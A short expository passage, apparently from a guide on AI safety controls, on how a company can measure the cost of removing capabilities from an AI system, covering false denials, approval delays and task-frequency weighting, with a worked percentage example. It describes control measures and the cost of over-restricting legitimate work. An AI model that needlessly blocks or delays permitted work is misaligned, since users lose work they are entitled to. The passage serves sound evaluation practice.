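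A company can get a more useful estimate from its own past work. For each forbidden outcome, the tester can pick a legitimate task that uses the same abilities and test both before and after the removal. The test should also include ordinary tasks that don't use those abilities, because a removal can disrupt them unexpectedly. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. If a summary waits two days for approval but still arrives, a completion rate alone would miss the delay. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, also suggests separating justified interruptions from unnecessary ones.

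The tester should then weight each kind of task by how often it occurs. Suppose a removal cuts success from 90% to 60% on tasks that use the removed ability, and these make up 5% of the company's work. If nothing else changes, overall success falls by only 1.5 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable if the removal prevents a leak, unless the 5% includes essential work, such as paying staff.
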